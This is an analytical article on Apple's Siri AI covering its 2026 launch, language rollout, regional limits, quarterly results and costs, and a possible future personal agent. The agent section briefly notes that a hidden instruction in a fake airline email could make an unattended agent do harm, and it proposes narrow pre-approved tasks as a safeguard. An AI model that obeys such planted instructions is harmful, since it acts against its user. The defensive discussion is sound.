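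The most likely local partner is Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba for the AI features of iPhones sold in China. He said this almost a year before Apple and Google announced their agreement, and it is unclear whether Apple's arrangement with Alibaba extends to Siri AI. Alibaba's models could replace Cloud Pro in China, but Apple would then have to maintain a second version of the assistant with different strengths and weaknesses.

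Apple's language plans don't suggest an early release in mainland China either. According to mobiFlip's *Deutsch ist nicht dabei* (2026), the languages due at the end of 2026 include traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, but not the simplified Chinese used on the mainland.

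## Release and use from September to December 2026

Apple announced a release date for Siri AI at its iPhone event on September 9, 2026, having previously said only that it would arrive "later this year." Lilian Rincon, who runs product marketing for Apple's AI, said the assistant would launch in English with iOS 27 on September 14 and in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, Hall reported. Apple kept to that schedule. The English release came 27 months after Peterson's demonstration involving her mother's flight.

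Apple could easily promise the September date because it was only five days away. The October date is better evidence of how well Apple now knew the state of its own software, because it was up to seven weeks away and covered five languages. Both dates fit what Federighi and Joswiak had said in 2025, that Apple would not give a date again until the product was nearly ready.

### What people got on September 14

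The release included the main features Apple had shown in June: personal context, on-screen awareness, world knowledge, actions in apps and the Siri app with its stored conversations. Apple still called the assistant a beta. It said Siri AI "begins rolling out today," which suggests that some people had to wait for it after installing iOS 27. Apple also excluded children under 13. *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* (Holt, 2026) noted that the company had not yet settled its problems in the EU and China.

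Apple's announcement, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026), gives a more ambitious example than most from June. A user asks what a relative suggested doing during an upcoming visit. Siri AI finds a message in which the relative proposed baking a family recipe, gets the recipe from an older email, and adds the ingredients to a grocery list in Reminders. To do this, it has to search two apps, match the recipe in the message to the one in the email, pick out the ingredients and run an action. Apple did not say how often such a sequence succeeds. In July, MacStories' reviewer had found sequences unreliable even when they involved only one screenshot.

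In another example, someone looking at a team's website asks Siri AI to add all the upcoming home games to the calendar. A season's schedule rarely fits on one screen, so Siri AI would need to get the text of the whole page from the browser or look up the schedule separately. If it used only the visible part, it would leave out the later games, and the user might not notice until after one of them had been played.

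The announcement is vaguer about other companies' apps. Apple said that Siri AI "already works seamlessly" with them, but its two examples were things it said users could "continue" to do, meaning the old Siri could already do them: texting a friend in WhatsApp and playing a book in Audible. Apple said users would "soon" be able to draft an email in Microsoft Outlook, find a homework assignment in the note-taking app Notability, and save a restaurant recommendation in the travel planner Tripsy.

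How soon each app supports Siri AI probably depends on whether Apple has published a schema for its type of content. Apple already had schemas for mail and notes, which Microsoft and Notability's developers could use. It had none for travel plans, so Tripsy may need the custom actions that Apple previewed in November and won't accept in App Store apps until spring.

### Languages and later updates

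Apple added the five languages on October 26 with iOS 27.2 and the matching updates for its other devices. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's plan to add traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year.

That would bring Siri AI to ten of Apple Intelligence's sixteen languages, leaving out simplified Chinese, Danish, Dutch, German, Italian and Swedish. Apple can't offer Siri AI in mainland China, where people use simplified Chinese, and the other five languages are spoken mostly in the EU, where iPhones don't have it. French, Spanish and Portuguese also have many speakers outside the EU. Apple seems to have started with the languages that would reach the most iPhones, although it has not said so.

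This order inconveniences European Mac owners, who can use Siri AI despite the dispute over the iPhone. The assistant works only on devices set to a supported language, so a German user has to run the Mac in English or another of the six languages. Nicolas pointed out that German was still missing after the October update.

Siri AI remained in beta after version 27.2. Apple kept the beta label on the first Siri for almost two years, until 2013, so the label may not be a good guide to how soon the company expects to finish. In the notice that came with the update, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI now speaks French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, and Spanish* (2026), Apple stated the usage limits more plainly than it had in June, listing Siri AI among the features with daily limits, along with photo editing, Image Playground and the use of AFM 3 Cloud in Shortcuts. The notice still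 gives no price for more access or a date when it will go on sale.

The next update, 27.3, reached developers as a beta on November 3 with the preview of custom actions and skills.

### How well the released version works

Christoffel (2026) called the assistant a huge upgrade in July and again in *Siri AI is coming*, published three days before the release. Heer also liked the finished version, apart from its speed.

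The summer comparisons of Siri AI with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app are a poor guide to the released version, because they used betas and Apple fixed some of the faults that reviewers had found. The other companies were also improving their models, so Siri AI could have become better over the summer without catching up. Simon's tests in October used newer software but covered only Core Advanced, which does not write Siri AI's long answers from the web.

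### Whether Siri AI sold iPhones

On November 2, Apple (2026) reported revenue of $114.5 billion for the quarter that ended on September 26, up 12 percent from a year earlier and a record for a September quarter. Looking ahead to the holiday season, Ternus listed the new iPhones in the press release, including the folding iPhone Duo, and added, "Together with the all-new Siri AI, it's an incredible lineup." The press release didn't include the number of people who used Siri AI or had installed iOS 27. Apple reported that the number of its active devices had reached a new high, but that count includes devices that can't run the assistant.

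iPhone revenue rose 17 percent to $57.6 billion, according to Evans (2026), in *Apple Q4 financials*. Siri AI can't explain much of that, because it was available for only the last 13 of the quarter's 91 days. Some people may have bought a phone earlier because of the June announcement, but there is no sign of it in the growth rate. Evans' figures imply that iPhone revenue grew about 22 percent in the three quarters before, when nobody outside the tests had Siri AI. Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, credits a strong year for the iPhone 17. He also warns that Apple had raised many of its prices, so part of the growth in revenue came from dearer products and not from selling more of them.

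The regional results don't suggest that Siri AI raised revenue either. The table shows growth in Apple's revenue from all products and services, as Evans reported.

| Region | Growth in the quarter | Siri AI on iPhones at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Greater China | 21% | Not in mainland China |
| Rest of Asia Pacific | 15% | English only |
| Europe | 11.5% | Not in the EU; English only elsewhere |
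| Americas | 10.2% | English only |
| Japan | −1.4% | English only |

Apple's sales grew fastest in the region where most customers could not get the assistant, and more slowly in the Americas, where it has the most English-speaking customers. A large early effect on sales is therefore unlikely. A small one is still possible, because sales also depend on exchange rates, local competition and product release dates. Apple's European figures also include India, the Middle East and Africa.

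There is also reason to expect a modest effect on upgrades. Anyone with an iPhone 15 Pro (2023) or a later model that supports Apple Intelligence got Siri AI in a free update. This was generous to the customers Apple had disappointed, but it gave them less reason to buy a new phone. People with older or cheaper models had the strongest reason to upgrade, but they could wait to hear whether Siri AI was any good.

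The holiday quarter will be the first full quarter with Siri AI, but it may be hard to tell from the results how much the assistant affected sales. Apple forecast total revenue growth of 7 to 10 percent, with sales limited by supply. If Apple can't make enough devices to meet demand, its sales won't fully reflect any extra demand from Siri AI. The iPhone Duo and the higher prices will also affect the results. A survey asking new owners why they bought their phones would be better evidence, though people can't always explain their purchases accurately.

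Investors had other concerns that evening. Michael Parekh (2026), writing in his newsletter *AI*, noted that Apple's growth had slowed from 16 percent in the previous quarter and that revenue in China had risen 21 percent but was more than $1 billion below estimates. The shares were flat after the results but fell later, after Apple forecast slower growth in services and lower profit margins for the holidays.

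### What the assistant costs Apple

Part of the expected fall in margins comes from Siri AI. According to Snell, Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said on the earnings call that the assistant would affect the accounts in two ways. Apple counts the cost of running it on servers as a cost of its services business. Apple will also treat Siri AI as part of what a customer pays for when buying a device, as it already does with Maps and iCloud, and will spread that part of the price over the life of the device.

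Apple now assigns part of a new iPhone's price to Siri AI and records that part as revenue over the phone's expected life instead of all at once. Apple has not disclosed the amount, but if it were $12 and the phone were expected to last four years, Apple would record $3 a year. This slightly lowers revenue at the time of sale but doesn't change what the customer pays. The buyers in the class action had similarly argued that the price of their phones included the Siri Apple had advertised.

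Apple expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, to fall from 47.9 percent in the September quarter to between 45 and 46 percent in the holiday quarter. Without a tariff refund, the September figure would have been about 47 percent. Evans attributes the decline to both memory prices and the rollout of Siri AI, though memory is probably a much larger cause. Ternus said Apple's commitments to buy components and manufacturing had grown by $33 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory. Google's technology reportedly costs Apple about $1 billion a year, plus Apple's own server costs, which it has not published.

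The company hopes to earn some of this back through iCloud+, whose subscribers get higher daily limits. Snell wrote that the plan was turning from online storage into a general membership, which in 100 countries now also includes Apple TV and the games service Apple Arcade. He thought analysts were glad to hear that Apple had a way to make money from AI. So far this hasn't visibly lifted services revenue, which grew almost 10 percent, its slowest rate in three years. Apple forecast only 8 to 9 percent growth for the holiday quarter. Analysts had expected 10.7 percent, according to a Reuters report excerpted in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026).

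Although Apple bought technology from Google, its own research and development spending rose by $11.2 billion to $45.8 billion in the fiscal year. Kevan Parekh had said in April that the company was investing in AI on top of its planned product spending. Using Google's technology did spare Apple from building enormous data centers, as its rivals were doing. In a Guardian report, a commentator said this "tepid approach" to infrastructure had preserved Apple's cash. In November 2026, the case for being late to AI looked fairly strong from an investor's point of view.

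### A personal agent

Job listings that surfaced in November 2026 suggest that Apple's next step is a personal agent. They are weak evidence, because they show only that Apple wants to hire people for this kind of work, and it has canceled projects that were much further along. But the direction is plausible, since Federighi said in June that the whole industry, including Apple, was building on agentic designs.

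Siri AI mostly waits for a request, answers or acts within seconds or minutes, and stops, whereas an agent keeps working toward a goal it has been given. With the flight from the 2024 keynote, for example, Siri AI is supposed to answer if the user asks when the plane lands. An agent could watch the flight all morning, notice a two-hour delay, find that it conflicts with the lunch reservation, ask the restaurant for a later table, and tell both the user and her mother, without anyone having to notice the conflict or ask about it.

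Apple already has some of the parts for an agent that runs all morning, including the search of personal data, the actions in apps, the skills it introduced in November and the small agent in the Passwords app. Such an agent would still need three things that are harder to add.

The agent has to store its plan while it works, but Private Cloud Compute deletes requests after answering them. Apple could keep the plan on the phone and send the servers only what each step requires, though the agent would then depend on the phone having power and a connection. Keeping the plan on the servers would be more convenient, but Apple would have to explain how long it stays there and who could access it.

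It also needs permission to act when the user isn't looking. If it asks for confirmation at every step, the user might as well change the reservation themselves, but without any confirmation, a hidden instruction in an email from a fake airline could do harm before anyone notices. As a compromise, the user could approve a narrow task in advance, such as moving this one reservation by up to three hours, and have the system refuse everything else.

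Finally, an agent would use more computing. If an ordinary question took two runs of a server model and a morning's work took a hundred, that work would use as much computing as fifty questions. These numbers are only illustrative, but Apple will probably have to set its daily limits and prices before it can offer an agent to everyone.

Rivals already offered products that did parts of this, including Claude Code, Codex, ChatGPT Work and the Google assistant that ordered Velasco's coffee and donut. Apple would be late again, but better access to messages and apps would give its agent a considerable advantage on the iPhone.

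### Whether a yearly cycle is too slow

Snell argued in June that Apple should release AI features throughout the year because a yearly software cycle can't keep up. Events that autumn give his argument some support. Developers asked in June for a way to offer their own actions, and Apple had a preview ready by November. Holding it for the next WWDC would have made them wait another seven months. Models also age quickly, so if Apple finalizes an assistant's abilities in June and releases it in September, it is already competing with newer assistants at launch.

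Apple also no longer follows the yearly cycle strictly. That autumn, it added five languages six weeks after the release and custom actions a week later. It can improve the server models at any time without requiring users to install an update, as long as it logs the new software so that devices will accept it. The models on the phone are harder to change because they take up gigabytes and have to work with the rest of the system.

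Apple has good reasons to keep a slower release schedule for some of this. Developers can't adapt their apps well if Apple changes the rules every month. A mistake in the software that sends people's messages also reaches everyone with a supported phone, while a mistake in a coding tool annoys a programmer who expected some faults. The long delay of Siri AI doesn't prove that the release schedule was at fault, because by Federighi's account the first version was not reliable enough, and more frequent releases would not have fixed that.

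The yearly conference also did harm by giving Apple a fixed date in June 2024 by which it wanted something impressive to say about AI. Apple announced features that it could not yet deliver. It could avoid repeating that by announcing an agent when people can try it, whatever the month.
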